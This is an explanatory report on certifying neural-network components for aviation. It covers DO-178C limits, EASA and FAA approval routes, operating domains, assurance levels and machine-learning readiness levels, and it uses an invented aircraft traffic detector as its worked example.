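# Certifying learned AI components before deployment: readiness levels, safety and interpretability gates, and audit evidence

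## Why learned components do not fit ordinary certification

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the ordinary software that supplies its input and uses its output. The learned part is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights until the outputs and answers mostly agree, so nobody writes down the rule that results.

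Such networks can spot debris on a runway or turn air traffic controllers' speech into text, jobs that are very hard to do with hand-written rules. Where a failure could injure people, a product needs more than a good demonstration before it enters service. Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product meets stated requirements for a stated use. Assurance is the work and evidence that justify confidence in a safety claim, whether or not they lead to a certificate. An audit is an examination of that work and its records by someone who did not do the work.

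Engineers also separate verification, which checks that a product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that those were the right requirements. A warning system may detect aircraft at exactly the distance its requirements name and still fail validation, because that distance leaves the pilot no time to turn. (Machine-learning engineers muddy the water by giving the name "validation data" to the examples they use for tuning a network while they build it.)

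An invented product, the traffic detector, serves as an example. A camera on a light aeroplane sends one-million-pixel pictures to a neural network with five million weights. The network marks any other aircraft in view. Ordinary software then sounds a tone and puts a symbol on the pilot's display, and the pilot decides what to do.

### How aviation certifies ordinary software

The usual certification standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published by the American body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. The standard is not law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, though "not the only means", of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules (FAA, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

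A high-level requirement might be that the traffic detector must sound its tone within half a second of a detection unless the pilot has muted it. A designer breaks this down into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, such as reading the detection message, checking the mute switch and driving the loudspeaker. Programmers write code for each low-level requirement, and testers write tests for every requirement. Trace records link each item to the ones above and below it, so a reviewer can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

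The developer then reruns the tests with a tool that measures structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests reach. Code that the tests never reach may be a function nobody intended, or it may mean that a test or a requirement is missing. Coverage measures differ in strictness. Take the instruction "if there is a detection and the tone is not muted, sound the tone". Statement coverage requires only that the tone instruction run, which takes one test. Decision coverage requires the whole condition to come out both true and false, which takes two. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires evidence that each half of the condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: a detection with the tone unmuted, a detection with the tone muted, and no detection with the tone unmuted.

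How much of this a developer must do depends on the harm a failure could cause, rated from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no safety effect). Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* reports 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at E. For some objectives, someone other than the software's developer must do the checking.

None of these steps measures safety directly. DO-178C leaves its own justification implicit, and NASA ran a project, Explicate '78, to write out the missing argument. Even so, the approach is appealing, largely because mistakes are hard to miss when people can read every step from intention to code and other people check each one.

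### Where the method breaks

The tone and display software of the traffic detector can go through all of this unchanged. The network is another matter. Each of its units does the same small sum, multiplying inputs by weights, adding them up with a constant and replacing a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A few hundred lines of code, mostly loops, are enough to repeat that sum across the whole network. The five million weights turn this arithmetic into an aircraft detector.

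*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) calls the first difficulty the traceability issue. An auditor can trace a line of the mute-switch code to the requirement it serves, but can't do the same for a single weight, because training adjusted all the weights together and people can't tell what a weight does from its value. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the company Xwing, 2023) adds that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them.

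DO-178C lets developers keep settings in a separate data file, such as a configuration table. A developer who treated a network's weights as such a file would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a short table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

Structural coverage is also a poor check on a neural network, because a network can pass without having learned its task. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. This happens because the code runs the same loops for every input, so a picture of an airliner and a picture of empty sky go through the same multiplications in the same order. If the traffic detector's five million trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the coverage report would be essentially the same. Researchers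 have proposed coverage measures for neural networks, but in 2022 Dmitriev and colleagues judged that the new methods in this area were often in their infancy.

Learned components also cause problems earlier, when developers write the requirements. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a set of slides from leading members of an aviation standards group, gives pedestrian detection as an example of a function that is hard to specify. Aircraft detection is no easier. The developer can require the traffic detector to report every aircraft above some size in the picture, but nobody can define in pixels what an aircraft looks like against every sky. The labelled training pictures supply that definition instead. If they include no gliders, the network may not learn to count gliders as aircraft, and no document will show that anyone chose to exclude them.

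The data form part of a learned component's specification. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), states that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". But the data cannot be the whole specification, because then nothing in them could count as an error. Someone has to state the system's requirements independently of the data, then check the data against them.

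The last difficulty is testing. A tester of ordinary software can often check one value from a range because the code shows that the program handles the whole range alike. With a network, the result for one input does not show how it will handle nearby inputs. In the simplest case, a score is a weighted sum of a million pixels, where each weight has size 0.001 and a positive score means "aircraft". Suppose every pixel changes by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one step of brightness in an ordinary image file and too small for a person to see. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the score rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 4, enough to move it from −2 to +2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the score by about 0.004. A real network is more complicated, but it is built from many weighted sums and can show the same sensitivity.

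Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that even moving a model from the training computers to the aircraft can change its outputs. The smaller flight computer runs the model in a different environment, and unless engineers strictly control the differences, the network's outputs in flight may differ slightly from those in testing.

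These problems matter less at the low end of the harm scale. Dmitriev and colleagues propose training the network before the software process begins, then treating the finished network as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the untraceable part is not assessed, and they conclude that a developer can meet every level D objective. The reasoning holds, but it depends on level D not requiring anyone to examine the network's internals.

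*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system that its full title calls certifiable at level C. But it also reports that identifying some of the low-level requirements is practically infeasible, that no relevant measure exists for how well tests cover them, and that code coverage is unrepresentative. EASA's guidance had no counterpart to several of the corresponding certification objectives, which the paper flags as a possible gap in the guidance. "Certifiable" therefore has to mean that an authority would accept other evidence in place of what these objectives require.

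### The Statement of Concerns

The industry reached a similar conclusion. In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, set up a joint committee that grew to more than 500 engineers and researchers, including regulators. Its first publication was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (AIR6988, 2021). The committee reviewed existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and whole systems, assessed whether typical machine-learning development was compatible with them, and outlined what a new standard would need. EUROCAE published the European edition as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021) and describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

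Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, summarise its main points. Most are the difficulties above on an industry-wide scale: standards that do not accommodate specifications in the form of data, training sets with gaps, unintended behaviour that the usual checks are poor at finding, and designs that neither their makers nor their users can readily interpret. Another concern is integration. If the tone software occasionally skips a warning, a programmer can fix the bug, but a network that occasionally misses an aircraft may be working as well as anyone could make it, so engineers must design the rest of the system to cope with the miss.

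The Statement is credible because the manufacturers who agreed to it had products to sell and little reason to exaggerate the obstacles. It is a review of standards, though, so it can show where the established method does not fit but not how dangerous any particular network is.

Agreeing on a remedy has taken longer. In February 2021 the committee's leaders planned to issue a first standard for machine learning in 2022. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which described the draft to the FAA in August 2025, reported that a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and that the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

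That page also attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for the networks at issue here. A network with fixed weights gives the same answer for the same picture, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues are closer to correct when they write that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. But nobody can work out the answer for a new picture by reading a requirement.

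### Two kinds of opacity

People call a network opaque, or a "black box", either because a reviewer who has all the weights still cannot tell why they produce the behaviour they do, or because the supplier withholds the weights. Suppose the maker of the traffic detector buys its network from another company as a sealed program. A contract or a regulator's demand could open the program within a week, but the five million numbers inside would be as hard to understand as before. Conversely, a supplier may keep secret a short list of rules that anyone could understand.

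Research, a simpler design or compensating evidence can address a lack of understanding. A lack of access requires inspection rights that cover the training data, the test results and the record of failed attempts as well as the weights. EASA's questions for authorities include what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, what they can review directly, and what may need independent assessment.

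Interpretability is also confused with explanation. Interpretability is the extent to which people can tell from a model's structure or internal workings why it behaves as it does. An explanation is information for a particular person about why an output came about. Gabreau and colleagues name four audiences with different needs: the developer, the end user, the authority and the accident investigator. A pilot using the traffic detector needs something to take in at a glance, perhaps a box around the distant aircraft. An investigator has months and wants the recorded inputs and internal states.

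The box may satisfy the pilot but still be misleading, because it shows where the network placed an aircraft but not whether the network responded to the aircraft or to the condensation trail behind it. Gabreau and colleagues therefore separately require that an explanation correctly reflect the process that generated the output. Checking this requires some access to the network's workings, so a helpful display can't replace interpretability.

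### Frozen, still learning, general-purpose

The traffic detector is the easy case because its weights stay frozen after training and it has one narrow job. The FAA calls such a model "learned" and one that keeps adjusting itself in service "learning". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will concentrate on learned models. A certificate applies to a definite item, and a network whose weights change after testing is no longer the item that was tested. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE likewise covers only non-adaptive models that learn from labelled examples, up to level C.

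Even when its weights are frozen, a general-purpose model such as a large language model has no finite list of requirements to verify it against, because it can do many tasks and was not built for one bounded function. EASA's first rule proposal leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, however, EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and to operations where the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026).

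### Who decides

The developer makes the first proposal, which may be a route other than DO-178C. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues recount that Collins chose a level D function in which the pilot always stays in the loop. It sent the FAA a paper on the network's design, intended use, operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved Issue Paper, the instrument it uses for questions that existing guidance does not settle. One of the three authors works for Collins, so the account comes from an interested party, but it shows that the applicant produces the evidence and the authority decides whether that kind of evidence is acceptable.

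An independent reviewer, who may be a colleague from another team or an outside assessor, checks the work without having done it. The reviewer can find faults and refuse to endorse a claim, but does not issue the certificate. The operator, such as an airline or a private owner, must keep the component within its approved conditions, train the people who use it and report problems.

Responsibility never passes to the software. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety places accountability with the system's designers and developers. For advanced automation, where there may be no pilot watching, EASA leaves open who remains responsible for the decision or action. It suggests this as one of several questions for authorities and applicants to discuss early.

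## Setting the intended use, the operating limits and the required rigour

Before collecting evidence, a developer must decide what the evidence has to show. A system that misses 1 aircraft in 1,000 may be good enough to help a pilot spot other aircraft, but far too unreliable to steer the aeroplane by itself. The developer therefore starts by describing what the component does, who uses it, where it must work and how it can fail. This description determines the assurance level, which is the rigour an authority demands of the development, and narrows the choice of approval route.

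### The intended function

Under EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024), the agency's guidance for machine-learning applications, the applicant first identifies the users, their responsibilities and their level of training. The applicant then lists the tasks users will do with the system, describes how people and machine share each task, and breaks down the system's function until it is clear which part the learned component performs.

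The traffic detector has one user, the pilot, and supports one task, keeping clear of other aircraft. It helps only with noticing them.

Even this modest use needs a specified detection range. Suppose the pilot takes 15 seconds to find the other aircraft, decide and turn. Two light aeroplanes flying head-on at 50 metres per second each close at 100 metres per second, so the tone must sound while they are at least 1,500 metres apart. The software may take half a second to sound it, which adds 50 metres, so the network must mark the other aircraft before it comes within 1,550 metres.

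The camera's pictures are 1,000 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so at that distance each pixel covers about 1.6 metres. A small aeroplane 8 metres across spans about five pixels, which a network may be able to recognise. A drone 1 metre across spans less than one pixel, so the developer leaves drones out of the intended function before anyone spends money on drone pictures.

| Item | The traffic detector (invented) |
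|---|---|
| Output | A tone and a symbol on the pilot's display |
| Operating limits | From 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset; clear of cloud; 300 to 3,000 metres above the ground; banked no more than 30 degrees |
| Targets | Aeroplanes, helicopters and gliders at least 8 metres across, in the 60 degrees ahead, closing at up to 100 metres per second |
| Encounter | A target on a converging course comes within 1,550 metres; this happens once per 10 flight hours |
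| Limit for the whole system | Silently misses at most 2 encounters in 1,000 |
| Limit for the network inside its domain | Misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000, shown at 95% confidence |

A miss is silent if the pilot gets neither a timely warning nor a notice that the detector is out of action. The aeroplane has 1,000 encounters in 10,000 flight hours, so the system is allowed to silently miss 2 of them, or one every 5,000 hours. Half of that allowance goes to the network, and the other half covers everything else, including a dirty lens, a dead loudspeaker and unnoticed conditions outside the operating limits. "At 95% confidence" means that a network whose true miss rate was above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

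### The operating limits

These limits are in the pilot's terms, but the network receives only pixels, so its developers also need limits on things like brightness, blur, haze and the angle between the camera and the sun. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for the finer description that applies to the learned component. The data team uses the finer description to decide which pictures to collect, and a monitor in flight can compare incoming pictures with it. Some limits depend on others. For example, a low sun matters when the aeroplane is flying towards it but hardly matters when the aeroplane is flying away.

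*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains. It proposes a standard table format for them.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed operating limits for a real product, a camera-based traffic detector that EASA studied jointly with its maker, the Swiss company Daedalean. The detector is for daytime flight in visual conditions, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft's nose within 30 degrees of level and its wings banked no more than 60 degrees. It covers 220 degrees from side to side and 66 degrees vertically. A tester can check each of these numbers, but not a phrase like "good visibility".

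### How much the component decides

EASA classifies applications by how people and machines share decisions. Issue 02 defines Levels 1 and 2 in detail and outlines Level 3. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities also lists a Level 0.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | A traffic detector at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Counts aircraft for later statistics |
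| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | Marks aircraft and sounds a tone |
| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | Full | Also suggests a left or right turn |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while a person can check and override everything | Full | Turns the aeroplane while the pilot watches |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person as events unfold | Partial | Acts as a virtual co-pilot |
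| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can step in after an alert | Limited | Flies a drone that a remote operator oversees |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None | Flies unattended |

The hypothetical detector is Level 1A. The applicant has to classify the system by the most it can ever do, and choose the higher level when in doubt. The classification concerns the tasks that a person does with the system. Pilots are not expected to supervise which pixels the network identifies as an aircraft, so the detector is not Level 3 just because the network does this by itself.

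Cima and colleagues describe two versions of the Daedalean system with the same operating limits. One informs a pilot, and the other feeds the flight computer of a fully autonomous aircraft. If poor light degrades the pictures, the pilot can look outside instead, but the autonomous aircraft needs another system that detects the loss and restores the safety margin. The same network could be used in both versions, but the developer would need much stronger evidence for the second.

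The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on potential harm. Both affect how many of EASA's objectives apply and how strictly. The initial analysis of use, safety, security and ethics is always required in full. Similarly, under EASA's approach, an AI tool used on the ground may need no qualification of its own if someone independently checks everything it produces.

### Failure modes and the assurance level

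The traffic detector can miss an aircraft, mark it too late, mark it in the wrong place, warn of one that isn't there, or stop working without notice. A wrong position may be worse than no warning, because it draws the pilot's attention away from where the aircraft actually is. After enough false alarms, the pilot mutes the warning tone.

Ordinary software around the network can also cause failures. In one of Cima and colleagues' examples, the network assigns a confidence of 0.45 to an aeroplane, 0.45 to a helicopter and 0.1 to no object. An aircraft is almost certainly present, and only its type is unclear. If the software sounds the tone only when a single type scores above 0.5, the system would miss the aircraft.

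EASA also expects the applicant to classify the sources of uncertainty. Some come from missing knowledge, such as a training set without gliders, and more data can reduce them. Others come from randomness in the data, such as camera noise, and will remain to some extent however many pictures the team collects. The applicant has to estimate the effect of both kinds on the whole system.

The worst credible effect then determines the assurance level. After a silent miss, the pilot has to spot the other aircraft by eye. If pilots do this nine times out of ten, 2 silent misses in 1,000 encounters become 2 in 10,000 that nobody sees, or one every 50,000 flight hours. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to spot the other aircraft, so the same miss may end in a collision. In this invented example, the safety team rates a silent miss by the advisory detector as major, which means level C. The autonomous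 version would be level A.

That difference decides whether EASA will consider the application. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially refuse learned components with any item at level A or B. The same applies to software assurance level (SWAL) 1 or 2 in air traffic management, and to AL 1, 2 or 3 on a further scale for ground systems. EASA set these limits because it has little operating experience with its own guidance, and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at these levels. Methods for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in examples without labelled answers, are even less mature, so EASA will accept it only at level D, SWAL 4 or AL 5. The traffic detector learns from labelled pictures, so EASA will consider it at level C.

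In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes develop two independent items at a lower level than the function they share, because the function fails only if both items do. In Issue 02, EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a learned component. Separate learned components in one system may have different levels. If the design relies on their independence, though, the applicant has to check that their errors are unrelated, because two networks trained on the same pictures may miss the same gliders.

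Newer drafts do not clearly change these limits. EASA's June 2026 announcement of Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3, does not mention allowing levels A and B. EASA's notice of its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, does not mention a change either, and the terms of reference for that rulemaking make Issue 02 its basis.

The limits may loosen slightly. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant drop one assurance level if it could show that the AI made operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge the claim, and the concession would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. This is one reader's account of a draft, so a developer starting now should plan on the 2024 limits.

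### From performance figures to safety requirements

Objective SA-01 of Issue 02 requires a safety assessment that covers the issues specific to machine learning. EASA suggests nine steps for getting from a network's test scores to safety requirements. For the traffic detector, the steps could be as follows.

1. Describe what goes into and comes out of the network and the ordinary software around it.
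2. List the failure modes.
3. Choose measures of performance and set early thresholds. The main one is the share of encounters missed, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.
4. Work out how the measures translate into the probability of each failure. If the network missed 1 picture in 10 and the misses were unrelated, it would miss three in a row only once in 1,000. But neighbouring pictures look almost alike, so misses come in runs, and the team has to count whole encounters.
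5. Estimate how much worse the network may do on new data, and add a margin. Suppose it misses 4 encounters in 10,000 in the data used to build it, and the analysis allows for up to 5 more in 10,000 on new data.
6. Recalculate the failure probability with the margin. The result is 9 in 10,000, just inside the limit of 10. If the margin had been too large, the team could have constrained the training further or changed the system's design.
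7. Work out what the ordinary software does to that figure. In the Daedalean system, software fills gaps by predicting where an aircraft has moved, which removes some misses. It also waits to confirm a new detection before reporting it, which costs time.
8. Find where the errors are concentrated, then limit the use or change the design. Suppose 4% of encounters have the sun behind the other aircraft and the network misses 2% of those. That gives 8 misses in 10,000 encounters, nearly the whole total.
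9. Write the safety requirements that follow, such as a notice to the pilot whenever the camera points near the sun.

The margin in step 5 is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on the data used to build it and its error on new data from the same source. EASA warns that these errors are averages. In this example, the average error is within the limit, but when the pilot flies towards the sun, the detector misses 1 aircraft in 50, twenty times the limit.

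EASA presents the nine steps as one possible approach and concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further study. The arithmetic is easy, but the claim that the development data resemble what the camera will capture in service needs defending. EASA has separate objectives for data and learning to cover that claim.

### Approval routes in late 2026

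Europe has no finished rules for learned components in aircraft. EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 as the aviation response to the EU's AI Act. It sets out general specifications for Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt them to particular areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but as of 10 September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

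In the meantime EASA handles applications one by one, using special conditions (extra requirements for a product with features that existing rules don't cover) and Certification Review Items (records of how the applicant and EASA settle a particular question). Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had already applied this way and expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

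One application was for a product much like the invented detector. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA did not mention such a certificate when it listed its recent AI work for the September conference, so the forecast is unconfirmed.

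The joint industry standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, is also late and is now due to be published at the end of 2026. EUROCAE plans to add supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027. The standard only goes up to level C because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

Publication may not settle the matter. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants requirements, and evidence from the deployed system, on six points:

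- how closely the outputs match the reference answers
- how the model behaves inside and outside its domain
- how large an error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence the results support
- how far a small change in the input changes the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA still agrees on the method case by case, as it did with Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, and prefers to begin with advisory functions at level D. A level C traffic detector would go beyond that. A company that wants to sell in both markets should raise the FAA's six points and EASA's objectives at the start, since test flights are expensive to repeat.

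### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Other industries also tie rigour to the possible harm and how well a person can prevent it. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The resulting levels run from A to D, and D is the strictest, whereas in aviation A is the strictest. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in vehicles. Following these documents does not give a manufacturer permission to sell a car. European authorities approve vehicle types, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

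The rigour required for medical software depends mainly on how a wrong decision could harm the patient. Under EU rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, and class III if a resulting decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, called a notified body, must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration itself reviews most higher-risk devices.

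The EU AI Act covers many industries. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment software, check their own compliance, which is called internal control. Providers of remote biometric identification and similar systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body. AI in medical devices goes through the existing medical device procedure, with the Act's requirements added. Article 108 applies those requirements to aviation less directly, through aviation law, which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

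The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When the role or the domain is wrong

A component with less authority needs less evidence, so a developer has a reason to describe its role modestly. That description may match the design but not how pilots use the component in flight. The calculation for the traffic detector assumed that pilots spot nine in ten of the aircraft it misses. If they come to trust the tone and look out less, they may spot only half. Encounters that nobody sees would then rise from one every 50,000 flight hours to one every 10,000, though the network has not changed. Whether the developer discovers this in trials with pilots or after an accident, the safety team has to reconsider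 the assurance level, and development records are difficult to produce afterwards if nobody kept them at the time.

The detector's role can also grow after approval. If a later update connects it to the autopilot, the same network moves from Level 1A to 2A or beyond, and the original safety assessment no longer describes the product.

A domain that is too wide causes a different problem. Suppose the developer removes the sunset limit to attract more buyers, 5% of encounters then occur at dusk, and the network misses 1 in 10 of those. Dusk alone then adds 5 misses per 1,000 encounters, more than twice the limit for the whole system. If the sunset limit had stayed, the detector could have switched itself off at dusk and alerted the pilot. Because dusk is now within the stated limits, a monitor built to those limits would not trigger, and the pilot would get no warning.

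The data team may catch the mistake when it looks for dusk pictures and finds too few. If it doesn't, the network may pass a test set with few dusk encounters. Very tight limits also cause problems, because pilots will learn to ignore a detector that is unavailable on every hazy afternoon.

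## Adding safety and interpretability gates to a readiness scale

The traffic detector now has an intended use, operating limits and a miss rate to meet, but its developer still has to decide when to check them. If the safety team doesn't look at the network until it is finished, the team may find problems that are slow to fix, such as training pictures that contain no gliders or missing records of failed training runs.

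Engineers often divide development into readiness levels, which describe how mature a technology is, from idea to operation. A gate is a review that a component must pass before work moves to the next level. Reviewers can include safety and interpretability in their checks at each gate.

### NASA's scale

The best-known scale is NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*, NASA introduced seven levels in the 1980s and later expanded them to nine. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, TRL 1 means researchers have reported the basic principles, and TRL 2 means they have formulated an application. At TRL 3, analysis and experiments show that the critical function works. Parts work together in a laboratory at TRL 4 and in a realistic setting at TRL 5, and TRL 6 calls for a high-fidelity prototype. At TRL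 7, a prototype works in the actual operating environment. The finished system has passed its tests at TRL 8 and completed a real mission at TRL 9.

NASA's *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion* describes a TRL as essentially a performance history. A system's TRL is that of its lowest-rated element, or lower still if the elements have never worked together. Proven technology that moves to a new setting drops to TRL 5, at least initially. A network with years of service on airliners would therefore start again at TRL 5 on a light aeroplane.

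### MLTRL, level by level

NASA describes each readiness level for hardware and software, but not for training data. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale to include data. Its Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) run from 0 to 9, with a review at each level.

| Level | Work | Data | Reviewers | Condition for moving on |
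|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Study the literature and work out the mathematics | None required, but the team considers what it could get | Head of the research team | Clear hypotheses, a research plan and a view on data |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on particular properties, with rough code | A representative sample, real or synthetic | Members of the research team | Experiments and mathematics stand up to colleagues' scrutiny, even if the results are poor |
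| 2. Proof of principle | Test in simulation and write formal research requirements | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Not specified | Reproducible results support the earlier claims |
| 3. System development | Write cleaner prototype code with tests | Much as before, plus fixed subsets for testing | Applied AI staff and engineers join | Sound interfaces, documentation and version control |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstrate the technology in a real scenario | Real and representative | Researchers, engineers, subject experts and product managers | Useful in at least one application, with limitations stated |
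| 5. Capability | Hand over from research to product development | As at Level 4, prepared for more users | Not specified, but stakeholders must agree | Research requirements all checked, product requirements drafted |
| 6. Application development | Write product-quality code | Hostile inputs, altered inputs and data from other sources | Not specified | Acceptable code and requirements, compliance with regulations |
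| 7. Integration | Fit the component into the larger system | A fixed reference set and deliberate data faults | Quality assurance staff play a key part | Adequate data pipelines and tests |
| 8. Mission-ready | Test the final form under expected conditions | Automatic logs of inputs and performance | Every group of stakeholders | Every requirement validated, then a decision to deploy or not |
| 9. Deployment | Monitor and maintain | Live inputs, outputs and signs of change | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals | None, but reviewers may send the component back |

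Up to Level 3, the traffic detector's team could work with only simulated pictures. At Level 4 it needs real ones, which tend to reveal problems that don't appear in clean data. Level 5 is meant to be hard to pass, because the organisation then commits money to a product and the people who built the model have to share what they know. Lavin and colleagues say teams commonly take a ready-made model, adjust it to their own data and deploy it, which amounts to skipping Levels 5 to 7.

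A project can start above Level 0 if it uses established methods. The paper describes a recycling app that started at Level 4 with a ready-made vision model. After starting, though, a team can't skip levels.

Each component has a TRL Card, a record that grows as the component advances. It lists the owners, reviewers, status and versions of the code, model and data. It also records things developers usually don't write down, such as their assumptions, biases in the data and difficult cases. The traffic detector's card might note that the network's training data includes few gliders and no snow-covered ground.

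MLTRL keeps NASA's rule that a system is only as ready as its least ready part, and it counts data pipelines as parts. If the detector's display is at Level 8, its network at Level 6 and the pipeline that delivers its training images at Level 4, the detector is at Level 4.

A switchback returns a component to a lower level, where it must meet that level's requirements again and pass the later reviews again. MLTRL has three kinds:

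- **Discovery switchbacks** follow a technical surprise. If a vision algorithm works only with a better camera than the product will have, the team may take it from Level 6 back to Level 3 and prove it on the cheaper camera.
- **Review switchbacks** come from the panel, often for reasons of funding or timing.
- **Embedded switchbacks** are part of the plan from the start. The paper lists returns from Level 4 to Level 2 and from Level 9 to Level 4.

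The paper is inconsistent about how far back a component must go if it changes after deployment. In the main text, any changed component returns to "Level 7 (integrations stage) or earlier", while in the methods section the planned return is to Level 4. A retrained traffic detector would need new integration tests if it returned to Level 7, and a return to Level 4 would also mean rechecking whether the pictures represent real flying.

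The evidence that MLTRL works consists of case histories. One team building a product that inspects metal surfaces for defects went back from Level 9 to Level 4 and applied its experience from the field. Data differed between sites enough to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the team added calibration to its automated checks. In a project that finds meteors in night-sky video, the team sent one promising feature back from Level 8 to Level 7 so that the rest could go ahead. These accounts show how people use the scale, but they come from its proponents, and no comparison team did similar work without it, so they can't show how many failures MLTRL prevents.

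### Where MLTRL already covers safety and interpretability

At every review, the panel goes through an ethics checklist that the organisation writes for itself, and the team reports ethical concerns on the card. Reviewers consider security and privacy at Level 4.

At Level 6, if users need explanations, the team builds them alongside the model and tests whether they faithfully reflect its decisions. Both steps must suit the intended users and tasks. The team also checks how the model performs on disturbed inputs and data from new sources.

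Level 7 adds tests of critical scenarios, such as an aircraft approaching out of the sun, and metamorphic tests, which check whether outputs change as they should when inputs change. For example, if a tester mirrors a picture from left to right, the detector's mark should move to the mirrored position.

By Level 8 the team must show how it validated every technical and product requirement. Lavin and colleagues also recommend shadow operation at this level, in which the component runs on live inputs but its outputs have no effect.

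Level 6 is late to start considering interpretability, because the team chose the type of model long before, and a team that has spent a year training a five-million-weight network has fewer options. An earlier start helped a particle-physics team in one of the paper's cases. The team chose a method that links each prediction to particular processes in a simulator, so interpretability was already available when scientists asked for it.

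### What MLTRL lacks

MLTRL does not require stricter reviews for components whose failure could do more harm. Lavin and colleagues concede that the full process may be excessive for simple uses, but they let each organisation decide what to drop.

The paper does have a formula for ranking requirements by risk:

risk = probability of failure × value

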